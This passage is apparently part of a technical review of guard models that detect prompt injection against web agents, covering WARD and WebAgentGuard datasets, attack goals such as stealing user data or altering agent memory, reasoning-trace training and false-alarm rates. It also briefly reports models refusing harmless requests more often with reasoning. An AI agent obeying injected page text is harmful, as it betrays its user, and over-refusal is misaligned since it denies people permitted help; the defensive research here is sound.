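That method fails when an attack fits its surroundings, as the kettle review does. Chen and colleagues describe a failure in which a user wanted affordable glasses and a page offered a script for finding low prices. The guard approved the page partly because the offer seemed to support the user's request. Training on random Alpaca sentences would rarely have prepared it for an attack so closely related to the task.

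Guards that look for misplaced instructions can also raise false alarms, because real pages are full of them. Forum users change the subject, and programmers paste commands into discussions. WebAgentGuard's larger version raised no false alarms in its own evaluation, but the clean pages in that test were GPT-5 pages with nothing added. When Cao and colleagues ran it on WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary tasks on working copies of websites, it flagged 13.1% of the pages that a GPT-4o agent visited. It flagged 19.6% on the Reddit copy and 18.5% on the GitLab copy, but only 6.2% on a map site, where strangers write less of the text. This pattern is what one would expect from a guard trained without examples of harmless interruptions, though the comparison doesn't prove that the clean examples caused the problem.

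### WARD-Base: overlays and native content

WARD-Base combines two kinds of attack, which Cao and colleagues produced in separate branches. The overlay branch puts attacks on top of real web pages. The team took the 50 most visited addresses in each of 21 Similarweb categories and kept 808 after filtering. For each address, they wrote or generated five harmless tasks and ran a web agent on them for up to 100 steps, saving the HTML and a screenshot at every step. They then added attack text in elements such as popups, banners, alert boxes and chat windows. An attack can appear in the HTML, the screenshot or both.

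The native branch puts attacks inside content that users would normally write. Researchers cannot safely plant attacks in strangers' emails or on a live social network, so Cao and colleagues built 20 imitation platforms for email, messaging, shopping, social media and collaborative work. On these platforms, the injection is a message, a post, a comment, a project's readme file or a product description. The kettle attack is closer to this branch because it is hidden in ordinary shop content rather than in an extra box on the screen.

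The team divided the sites before generating any attacks:

| Set | Real addresses | Simulated platforms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-Base | 709 | 10 | Main training |
| WARD-Seed | 49 | 4 | Later training against adaptive attacks |
| WARD-Test | 50 | 6 | Evaluation |

No address or platform appears in more than one set, although the attacks in WARD-Base and WARD-Test come from the same procedure.

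The attacks have six kinds of goal: stealing user information, taking unauthorized actions, producing prohibited content, making the agent take one wrong step on the page, altering its memory, and making it worse at the user's task. Cao and colleagues prepared 100 specific goals for each of the first five. For the sixth, a language model invented a distraction to suit the user's task. This range is much broader than BrowseSafe's focus on data theft, and the kettle review would count as an attack under it.

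The boundary is less clear for persuasive content that belongs on the site. In the instructions for the released model, Cao and colleagues define malicious content as an attempt to manipulate the agent away from the user's task. Benign content may include advertising that does not try to control the agent "in an unsafe way". Presumably, a banner may advertise the £90 kettle but not tell shopping agents to buy it. A guard has to learn the many cases in between from examples.

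### Harmless text in the same channels

For each original page, Cao and colleagues created a malicious version and a benign version. They chose an injection channel $c$, such as a popup, and a location $\ell$, meaning the HTML, the screenshot or both. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, then wrote the inserted text $p$:

$$p \sim \begin{cases} \text{VLM}(H_0, S_0, I, g, c, \ell) & \text{for a malicious example} \\ \text{VLM}(H_0, S_0, I, c, \ell) & \text{for a benign example} \end{cases}$$

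Here $H_0$ and $S_0$ are the original HTML and screenshot, and $I$ is the user's instruction. The inputs differ only in the attack goal $g$. A shop page might therefore get a popup designed to obtain the user's password in one version and a popup about delivery times in the other. WARD-Base has 86,783 malicious examples and 90,802 benign ones.

Bayes' rule shows why the benign popup matters. The odds that a page with channel $c$ is an attack are

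$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid c)}{P(\text{benign} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{malicious})}{P(c \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

If popups appeared only on malicious pages, the first fraction on the right would be infinite, and a guard could label every page with a popup correctly without reading the popup. When popups are equally common in both classes, the fraction is 1 and a popup's presence gives no information about the label, so the guard has to use the popup's text.

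BrowseSafe's distractors apply the same principle, but mainly to hidden parts of the HTML. Chen and colleagues paired clean and injected pages, which does not have the same effect. The two pages share a background and only one contains an insertion, so a guard can tell them apart by detecting any insertion.

### Coverage and volume

WARD-Base is about 28 times the size of the WebAgentGuard dataset, so WARD's better results might come from volume alone. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence against this by training the same 0.8-billion-parameter model on each branch alone and on both together. The table gives its recall on WARD-Test and three outside benchmarks. PopUp puts misleading popups in screenshots, EIA puts attacks in HTML forms, and VPI-Bench uses forms, messages and emails.

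| Training data | PopUp | VPI-Bench | EIA | WARD-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native branch only | 81.17% | 99.35% | 87.84% | 95.33% |
| Overlay branch only | 100% | 76.47% | 100% | 86.40% |
| Both branches | 99.74% | 98.69% | 100% | 98.80% |

A guard trained on one branch of the data works best on attacks that resemble those in that branch. The native branch includes emails and messages but no popups, and a guard trained only on it missed 505 of the 2,682 injected pages in PopUp. The overlay branch includes popups but no emails, and a guard trained only on it missed 72 of the 306 pages in VPI-Bench. A guard trained on both branches missed 7 pages in PopUp and 4 in VPI-Bench.

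Each branch won on one benchmark and lost on the other. The amount of data alone doesn't explain this, since the branch with more examples should then have won on both. A model with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 88.23% on PopUp after native training and 80.39% on VPI-Bench after overlay training. The extra parameters helped but didn't make up for the missing kind of example.

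The combined training set is also larger than either branch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing the data from the effect of having more of it. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of examples and change only the mixture. The published comparison also reports recall but not false positive rates, so some versions may have caught more attacks by flagging more pages overall.

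A guard can sometimes catch attacks in channels missing from its training data. Cao and colleagues don't list form fields among the channels for either branch, yet a guard trained only on overlays caught every attack in EIA. Some of what it learned from banners and popups evidently carried over to forms, but not reliably to emails. Along with BrowseSafe's large drop on new placements, this suggests that a developer whose guard misses attacks in calendar invitations should add calendar invitations to the training data before considering more pages of the kinds it already has.

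### When one model family writes the data

A language model can write thousands of varied attacks cheaply, but its writing habits may recur throughout the data. In WebAgentGuard, GPT-5 wrote the pages, the user instructions and the reasoning. The Alpaca sentences were the main text not written by GPT-5, so the guard could learn to detect a change of author. On a real forum, hundreds of people write in different styles, so a change of author doesn't indicate an attack.

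WARD-Base has less of this problem. Its overlay pages are real, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the harmless insertions and the attacks, so Gemini's style does not reveal the label. But Gemini also wrote the reasoning used for training, and in the later adaptive stage it both generated attacks and judged which were valid. If Gemini rarely produces a certain kind of attack, that kind may be missing from every stage.

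The labels can also be wrong. A model prompted to write an attack may produce text too weak to mislead anyone, and one prompted to write a harmless notice may produce a pushy one. In the adaptive stage, Cao and colleagues had Gemini reject attacks that were too weak or nearly harmless, but they describe no equivalent check on the inserted text in WARD-Base. They do compare the conclusion of the generated reasoning with the assigned label, but this could lead Gemini to justify a wrong label instead of correcting it.

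Test scores can also look better when the model being tested wrote the attacks. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted to act as a guard, had the highest accuracy of the general models on WARD-Test, at 96.4%. It came second to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on PopUp and was behind both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini on VPI-Bench. Gemini may recognize attacks more easily when it wrote them, but its lead on WARD-Test was only about one percentage point and could have other causes.

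The outside benchmarks are a better check, but they are not equally independent. Tri Cao was first author of both the WARD paper and VPI-Bench, so the same researcher's ideas about what attacks look like may have shaped both the training data and the test. EIA and PopUp come from separate teams.

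## How is a guard trained to reason before it decides?

A reasoning guard writes an analysis of the page, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its label. Developers usually train it with supervised fine-tuning on traces written by a larger model, then use reinforcement learning to reward the guard's own traces that end in the correct label.

The guard has to write its trace before the label, because each token a language model writes can depend only on the tokens before it. A trace written after the label could justify the decision but not affect it. WARD's output format therefore puts the analysis first, then the attacker's goal and the location of the attack, and finally the label. The prompt also requires a full analysis of clean pages.

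### From jailbreak guards to web pages

The method comes from guards against jailbreaks. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Existing datasets had labels for these questions but no reasoning, so the team gave GPT-4o each request and reply with the correct labels and had it write the reasoning that led to them. This produced about 127,000 training examples with 460,000 reasoning steps.

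After fine-tuning a model on these traces, the team had it answer each example several times and kept the examples with both right and wrong answers. They then used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model on pairs of these answers, so that it would prefer the right answer, including its reasoning, over the wrong one. They gave more weight to examples the model got wrong more often.

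In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) extended the guard to images and replaced DPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement-learning method that WebAgentGuard and WARD later used. To find difficult examples, they ran the fine-tuned model on the whole dataset four times and kept only the examples it got wrong every time. They also joined some of these examples in pairs and labelled a pair harmful if either example was harmful, so the guard had to detect harmful material mixed with harmless material.

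Liu and colleagues warned that GuardReasoner-VL might do poorly on indirect attacks against agents that use computers, and it later detected almost none of the injected web pages it was tested on. Its training method was more useful for the web than the guard itself. Yulin Chen and Tri Cao both worked on GuardReasoner-VL before they were first authors on the WebAgentGuard and WARD papers, respectively.

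Researchers often expect reasoning to help guards handle unfamiliar attacks. For example, *RSafe* (2025), a paper on another jailbreak guard trained with reinforcement learning, describes this as an expected benefit under adversarial conditions and for new categories of harm.

### Two ways to write the traces

GPT-5 wrote the reasoning traces used to train WebAgentGuard. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's instruction, the screenshot, the processed HTML and the true label, and told it to reason as if it did not know the label. They then removed any trace that leaked the label during the reasoning or ended in the wrong answer.

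This filter can remove traces that openly refer to the known answer, but the answer still influences the reasoning in the traces that remain. If GPT-5 is told that the kettle page contains an injection, it will search until it finds the review, which it might otherwise have missed, and then describe the review as an obvious warning sign. The guard learns to write that description, but it may not learn to find the review without being told that the page contains an injection.

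Clean pages carry the opposite risk. If GPT-5 is told that a page is clean, it has to explain away anything that looks odd, and a guard trained on hundreds of such explanations may learn to explain away attacks too. In two failures that Chen and colleagues describe, WebAgentGuard identified the injected instruction early in its trace but still classified the page as clean. Training on such explanations could have caused these failures, though there are other possible causes.

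Cao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write a reasoning trace for each WARD example. Before getting any hints, the model reads the page and the user's instruction, then writes an analysis, the attacker's goal, the location of the attack and a label. An evaluator compares the label and location with the true ones. It doesn't require an exact match for the goal, which could be worded in many ways. If the label and location are correct, the trace goes into the training data. If not, the evaluator returns a hint and the model tries again. Cao and colleagues argue that this encourages the model to reason from the page instead of relying on the true answer.

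The argument is reasonable for examples that Gemini labels correctly on its first attempt. But there are only two labels, so a hint that the first label was wrong also reveals the right one. Gemini then writes a trace towards an answer it has already been given, much as GPT-5 did.

This probably affects a small share of the data. If Gemini was as accurate on WARD-Base as on WARD-Test (96.4%), it would have needed a hint about the label for roughly 6,400 examples. But these would be the hardest examples for Gemini, and they probably include the subtle attacks for which a guard most needs a good demonstration.

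Under either method, a trace can have the correct label but faulty reasoning. For example, it could attribute the attack to a harmless cookie notice instead of the kettle review. Checking the location makes lucky guesses less likely, because the generator must also identify whether the attack is in the HTML, the screenshot or both. But the faulty trace still passes if the cookie notice and the review are both in the HTML. Training on traces that Gemini gets right unaided may also teach the guard Gemini's habits about what counts as evidence.

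Both methods risk justifying wrong labels, and the GuardReasoner project gives some idea of how common disputable labels are in human-labelled safety data. Liu and colleagues had three annotators review cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark. With the corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter guard's average F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. This probably overstates the problem, because the annotators saw the guard's predictions and explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors. Still, if even some of the corrections are right, a teacher model that must agree with every label will sometimes have to justify a wrong one.

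### Supervised fine-tuning on the traces

Let $I_i$ be the user's instruction for training example $i$, $T_i$ the processed HTML and $S_i$ the screenshot. The target output $y_i$ contains the whole trace followed by the label. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log P_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid I_i, T_i, S_i, y_{i,<t})$$

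The inner sum runs over the target's tokens. At each position, the model takes the inputs and the teacher's text so far, $y_{i,<t}$, and assigns a probability to the teacher's next token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Lowering the total makes the model more likely to produce the teacher's output.

The training loss gives every token equal weight, although the label matters far more than any single word of the analysis. WebAgentGuard wrote about 400 tokens per page when Cao and colleagues ran it on ordinary browsing tasks, and only a few of those can have been the label. Most of the loss for such an output comes from the wording of the reasoning, so a model can reduce it considerably by imitating GPT-5's style. WARD wrote about 130 tokens per page, which gives the label a larger share of the loss. Its output also includes fields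 for the attack's location and goal, which require specific claims about the page.

Another limitation is that the model always continues from the teacher's text during fine-tuning. In use, it continues from its own text, so if it misreads the kettle review in its first sentence, it has to continue from that mistake. It has had little practice at recovering, because the teacher's traces lead to the right answer.

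### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning because they thought fine-tuning was too limited by its examples to prepare a guard for unfamiliar pages. They used GRPO, which has the guard answer the same page several times (five for WebAgentGuard) and compares each answer with the others. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had a trace and a label in the required format and the label was correct, and 0 otherwise.

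GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the guard reads the injected kettle page five times and its rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong answer has one of (0 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about −1.22. Training makes the three correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

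The advantage applies to the whole answer. If one of the three correct answers flagged the page because of the cookie notice, its faulty reasoning gets the same +0.82 as the reasoning in an answer that flagged the page because of the review. Training with this reward teaches the guard to reach the right label, and it improves the reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning produces the right label more often.

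The size of the push depends on how many of the five answers were correct:

| Correct answers out of five | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | No signal |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | No signal | – |

Rare successes get a large positive advantage, and rare mistakes get a large negative one. When all five rewards are equal, each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero.

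The full objective limits how far the model moves in one update:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GuardReasoner-VL omits this penalty so that training can change the model more freely.

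### When the rewards give no signal

Chen and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with GRPO, without any fine-tuning, on two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. The 4-billion-parameter version improved a great deal, but the 8-billion-parameter version scored exactly the same as before. They found that the larger model did not reliably follow the output format, so its rewards were all zero and gave GRPO no training signal.

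This was a formatting problem and doesn't mean the larger model was worse at recognizing attacks. Before training, it had caught 42% of the attacks in VPI-Bench, slightly more than the smaller model. The evaluation must have accepted some answers that the reward would have rejected, perhaps because they had a label but no properly marked trace. A few fine-tuning examples or partial credit for correct formatting might have been enough to get training started.

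Reinforcement learning also gets little signal from a guard that is nearly always right. After fine-tuning, both versions of WebAgentGuard labelled 99.2% of their developers' own evaluation pages correctly. If a guard did equally well on the pages for reinforcement learning, and its errors were independent from one answer to the next, all five answers would be correct on about 96% of those pages. Only about 140 of the 3,454 pages would then give any signal on the first pass. The number would be lower if the errors were concentrated on a few difficult pages.

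GuardReasoner-VL's search for hard examples helps to avoid groups in which every answer is right, but it makes groups in which every answer is wrong more likely. Its reward still produces a signal in those groups because it depends on length:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(l, c)^2}$$

The score $r_{\text{safety}}$ is 1 when the guard gets both tasks right and 0 when it gets both wrong or breaks the format. The trace length $l$ is scaled to between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a cutoff. A fully correct answer gets a reward of 0 at any length. With $c = 1$, a completely wrong answer gets −4 if its trace is half the maximum length and −1 if its trace is the maximum length.

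Liu and colleagues intended this to encourage the model to think more about questions it gets wrong. But in a group where every answer is equally wrong, the longer ones have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. The 7-billion-parameter guard wrote longer answers as training went on. A version with $c = 1/6$, which gets no benefit from length beyond that point, averaged 180 tokens instead of 208, and its F1 was 77.2% instead of 78.3%.

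Cao and colleagues use a simpler graded reward in WARD's later adversarial training. An answer with the right label gets 1 if the location is also right and 0.5 if it isn't. A group of answers whose labels are all correct can therefore still give a signal about where the attack is.

### How much reinforcement learning added

Chen and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes by training versions of WebAgentGuard that skipped that stage. The table gives accuracy on their own evaluation pages and recall on the 306 pages of VPI-Bench.

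| Training | 4B, own pages | 4B, VPI-Bench | 8B, own pages | 8B, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.20% | 40.52% | 53.20% | 42.16% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 91.00% | 73.53% | 53.20% | 42.16% |
| Fine-tuning only | 99.20% | 84.97% | 99.20% | 84.31% |
| Both | 98.20% | 85.95% | 99.20% | 87.58% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised the number of VPI-Bench attacks caught from 124 to 260 for the smaller model and from 129 to 258 for the larger one. After reinforcement learning was added, the smaller model caught 3 more attacks and the larger one caught 10 more, but the smaller model also made 10 more errors on its developers' 1,000 evaluation pages.

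GuardReasoner followed a similar pattern, although its second stage was DPO. On average across its three tasks, fine-tuning on reasoning traces raised F1 by 6 to 16 points over fine-tuning on the same source datasets without reasoning. DPO then added 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves generalization once a model can follow the format. Both models did better on VPI-Bench, which supports this conclusion, but the gains are too small to support it strongly. A gain of three pages out of 306 could easily be chance. A gain of ten is more promising, but its significance depends on how many pages each version of the guard got right that the other got wrong, which can't be determined from the totals. If reinforcement learning corrected 10 errors and introduced none, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in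 500 trials. If it corrected 20 and introduced 10, the probability would be about one in ten. Both calculations treat the pages as independent, which may overstate the significance because the benchmark has only five platforms.

Reinforcement learning also used 3,454 pages beyond the 1,921 in the fine-tuning set, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data. The researchers could have separated the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning by writing traces for the extra pages and fine-tuning a guard on all 5,375.

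VPI-Bench measures only recall, so the gain could also come from the guard flagging pages more readily. The finished 8-billion-parameter guard raised many false alarms on WebArena. Reinforcement learning's effect on the false-alarm rate is unknown because there is no WebArena result for the version that had only fine-tuning.

The smaller model that was not fine-tuned on GPT-5's traces is better evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something general. Rewarding it for correct labels on synthetic pages raised the number of attacks it caught in VPI-Bench, a benchmark generated by other procedures, from 124 to 225. Fine-tuning on GPT-5's traces still worked better and used fewer pages.

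A guard can also do very well on VPI-Bench without reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on WARD-Base alone, WARD's smaller model missed 4 attacks, compared with 38 for the 8-billion-parameter WebAgentGuard after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The two guards have different base models, and WARD had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training methods. Still, a developer with a limited budget has more reason to widen the range of fine-tuning pages than to add reinforcement learning to a narrow set.

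## Does written reasoning make detection better?

The most direct test would train two guards from the same base model on the same pages, one to write its reasoning before the label and the other to give only the label, and compare them on the same test pages. Chen and colleagues did not run this test for WebAgentGuard. They compared versions with and without fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but both methods trained the model to write its reasoning first. The WARD paper does not appear to include the test either, so most of the available evidence comes from guards that moderate harmful content, plus a few tests on prompt injection outside the web.

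### The missing comparison

WebAgentGuard easily beat guards that give only a verdict. On its developers' evaluation pages, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 98.4% of injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 2.6%. But WebAgentGuard has about 90 times as many parameters, receives the screenshot and the user's instruction, and was trained on pages made the same way as the test pages. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

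GuardReasoner-VL also writes reasoning and, with 7 billion parameters, is nearly as large as WebAgentGuard. It caught 0.2% of the same injections, or one page out of 500, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no guard training, caught 17 pages. GuardReasoner-VL was trained as a jailbreak guard to look for harmful requests, so its analysis could be sensible and its label still wrong. It did better on EIA, where it caught 58.9% of the attacks, perhaps because a request for private data looks more like the harmful material in its training. Written reasoning is not enough without suitable training data.

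A developer who wanted to measure the effect of reasoning would need three versions of one guard:

| Version | Learns to produce | Writes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | Trace, then label | Trace, then label |
| Reasoning off | Trace, then label | Label only |
| Label-only twin | Label only | Label only |

Comparing "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" measures the effect of writing a reasoning trace at inference time. The "reasoning off" model was still trained on traces, so comparing it with the matching model trained only on labels shows whether training on traces helps even when the model doesn't write one.

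Researchers in neighbouring fields train pairs of models that differ only in whether they write out their reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a small model that checks claims against source documents, and a second model with the same architecture, data and training settings that learned to give only the answer. Doing the same for WebAgentGuard's fine-tuning stage would mean deleting the reasoning traces from its 1,921 examples and training again, which would take little compute by the standards of the field.

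### Accuracy and recall in *Reasoning's Razor*

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compares the same models with reasoning on and off, on two tasks where false alarms are a serious problem. In safety detection, the model classifies a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it checks whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer.

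The researchers tested eight general models on both tasks without further training. Three, including QwQ-32B, reason by default, so they turned reasoning off by giving these models an empty reasoning section. They also tested three fine-tuned models: Llama-3-8B trained on the GuardReasoner data for safety, and two sizes of Lynx, an existing hallucination detector.

To compare the modes at the same false positive rate, the researchers needed a score for each text as well as a label. They took the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible labels as its next token:

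$$s(x) = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{unsafe}) + p(\text{safe})}$$

With reasoning on, these probabilities were read after the model had finished its trace. By default, the model flags a text if its score is above 0.5. A second test raised the threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, then measured how many unsafe ones it still caught.

| Model and task | Reasoning | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% |
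|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | On | 80.6% | 13.8% | 46.0% |
| | Off | 76.9% | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | On | 80.6% | 8.1% | 40.2% |
| | Off | 80.4% | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | On | 83.0% | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| | Off | 71.9% | 46.5% | 59.0% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but it lowered average recall at the 1% limit in all 19. The loss in recall usually shrank as the limit loosened, and at the 5% limit Lynx-8B had higher average recall with reasoning than without it.

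Some of the accuracy gain from reasoning on safety may come from where the default threshold of 0.5 falls. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. For the fine-tuned Llama model, it was 85.5% with reasoning and 88.4% without. The model therefore separated the two classes better without reasoning, even though it made more mistakes at the default threshold. A better threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without reasoning.

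Reasoning raised AUROC in seven of the ten models tested on hallucination detection, but lowered it in seven of the nine tested on safety. Checking an answer against a document means comparing two texts, sometimes over several steps, and the largest gains came on questions of that kind. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs, and from 60.2% to 89.5% on questions about company finances.

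### Confident errors

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence. With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned Llama model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many for inputs it misclassified. More of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7 when reasoning was off.

Suppose a guard is tested on 1,000 clean pages and may wrongly flag at most 1% of them, or 10 pages. With reasoning off, it wrongly flags 30 clean pages at the default threshold, with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and scores most attacks above 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes all 30 false alarms and still catches most attacks. With reasoning on, the guard wrongly flags only 20 clean pages, but it scores each of them at about 0.99, the same as the attacks. To remove 10 of those false alarms, the developer has to set the threshold inside that cluster of scores, so the guard misses many attacks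 too. In this example, reasoning reduces false alarms at the default threshold but makes the guard much worse under the 1% limit.

Clean texts that score as high as attacks, or higher, reduce recall at a given false-positive limit. Extreme scores alone do not, because recall would stay the same if reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 without changing their order.

To test whether reasoning creates the confidence, the researchers stopped models partway through their traces and recorded the score at each point. In one example, the model gave a safe request a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of the trace and 99% at the end. Scores also rose on average across all the false positives. This average is limited evidence, because a false positive by definition ends above 0.5, so any that started lower had to rise. The comparison of scores with reasoning on and off is stronger evidence.

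Reasoning reduced recall more after fine-tuning on the GuardReasoner data, even though the training examples included reasoning traces. Before training, Llama-3-8B had a recall of 29.5% at the 1% limit with reasoning and 31.8% without. After training, recall fell to 13.8% with reasoning and rose to 40.0% without.

### Scores and remedies

A developer could also ask the guard to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the safety task. At the 1% limit, average recall was as follows:

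| Type of score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Self-stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the self-stated scores, but they were still worse than token probabilities. With reasoning off, the self-stated scores gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets. Self-stated scores and token probabilities ranked texts in a similar order, so the researchers suspect that the self-stated scores are too coarse. If a model answers "95" for hundreds of texts, no threshold can separate them.

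Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least 90% certain helped somewhat. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. But across the datasets, detection at the strict limit was generally still better without reasoning.

Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% with reasoning off, 70.6% with reasoning on and 79.2% with the average. Chegini and colleagues say the combination consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their safety results are a little less favourable. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average had the highest accuracy, 82.2%, but its recall was 33.0%, below the 36.1% with reasoning off. Averaging is still a sensible compromise for a developer who can run both modes.

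### From moderation to web pages

These results apply only partly to web-agent guards. A safety classifier usually reads a short request that is harmful or harmless on its own. An injection may be one sentence in a long page, and whether it is an attack can depend on what the user asked for. That makes injection detection more like hallucination detection, where reasoning helped to rank the examples but average recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell.

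A strict limit on false positives matters at least as much on the web, where injections may be so rare that even a 1% rate is too high. With the limit set at 0.1%, the fine-tuned Llama model caught 3.7% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 19.8% without it.

But a reasoning guard can avoid this problem if it makes few confident errors. QwQ-32B did well on CovidQA because it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold. WARD, which also writes reasoning, raised few false alarms on ordinary browsing tasks. WebAgentGuard is more worrying because it raised many on WebArena. If it gives those clean pages the same near-certain scores as real attacks, raising the threshold won't fix the false alarms. Chen and colleagues report only its final labels, so their results don't show how much recall it would keep at a stricter threshold.

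### Tests on prompt injection

The closest test of whether reasoning helps detect injection is in *AprielGuard* (2025), about an 8-billion-parameter guard from the software company ServiceNow. The guard detects harmful content and, separately, adversarial attacks, which include both prompt injections and jailbreaks. It can answer with or without reasoning, as can Granite Guardian 3.3, an IBM guard of the same size. ServiceNow's researchers tested both guards in both modes on public collections of attacks and on their own simulated agent workflows, where attacks can appear in places such as tool inputs, the agent's memory or messages between agents.

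| Guard and test | Recall, reasoning on | Recall, reasoning off | False positive rate, on | False positive rate, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard, public collections | 91% | 92% | 11% | 11% |
| AprielGuard, agent workflows | 84% | 91% | 2% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, public collections | 69% | 81% | 12% | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, agent workflows | 17% | 21% | 6% | 6% |

Reasoning lowered recall in every row and never lowered the rounded false positive rate, so the guards were not simply flagging fewer inputs of every kind. AprielGuard missed roughly 220 more of the workflow test's 3,157 attacks when it reasoned, a large effect on the test that most resembles a web agent's work.

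The public collections mostly contain jailbreaks, so their averages are weaker evidence about injection. With reasoning, AprielGuard's F1 stayed at 0.73 on one of the two larger collections named for prompt injection and fell from 0.87 to 0.85 on the other. It rose from 0.68 to 0.71 on the smallest, which has 116 texts. None of these tests used full web pages or screenshots, and the team that built the guard also built the workflow test.

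*PromptSleuth* (2025) tested injection detection alone, on a smaller set of 57 harmless inputs and 43 attacks. It prompted several commercial models with and without a requirement to explain their reasoning. The requirement did not consistently improve accuracy, and it nearly doubled the response time. With only 43 attacks, each one accounts for 2.3 percentage points of recall, so the test could easily miss a modest benefit.

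Other comparisons of general models suggest the same. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderating content under changing rules, turning on reasoning lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 across classes from 0.57 to 0.47. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how models decide whether to refuse a request. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result with and without reasoning, depending on the model and prompts. No model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning, three of the models tended to comply too readily and a fourth refused more often.

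### Twins trained on the same data

Every comparison so far ran one model with reasoning turned on and then off. This can put the model at a disadvantage with reasoning off if it learned to decide only after writing out its reasoning. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, avoided this problem by training two matched models on the 127,465 moderation examples from the GuardReasoner project. One learned to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other only the verdict.

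With Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na trained each version three times from different random starting points, and the scores varied by at most about 0.4, so the difference is negligible. T5, an older and smaller model, scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. Na gives this result less weight because T5 may have trouble recovering from its own mistakes when it writes long outputs.

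This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim in the GuardReasoner paper that reasoning improves both performance and generalization. Na objects that the gains reported for reasoning guards may also come from differences in architecture, size, data or training objective. In Na's evaluation, the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.05, less than a point above the matching model trained to give only a verdict. Na's experiment is the better test of reasoning itself, because it changes only what the model learns to write.

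Na also argues that the trace often justifies a decision the model has already made. In symbols, let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the true label and $R$ the trace. The model writes $R$ from $X$ alone, so

$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

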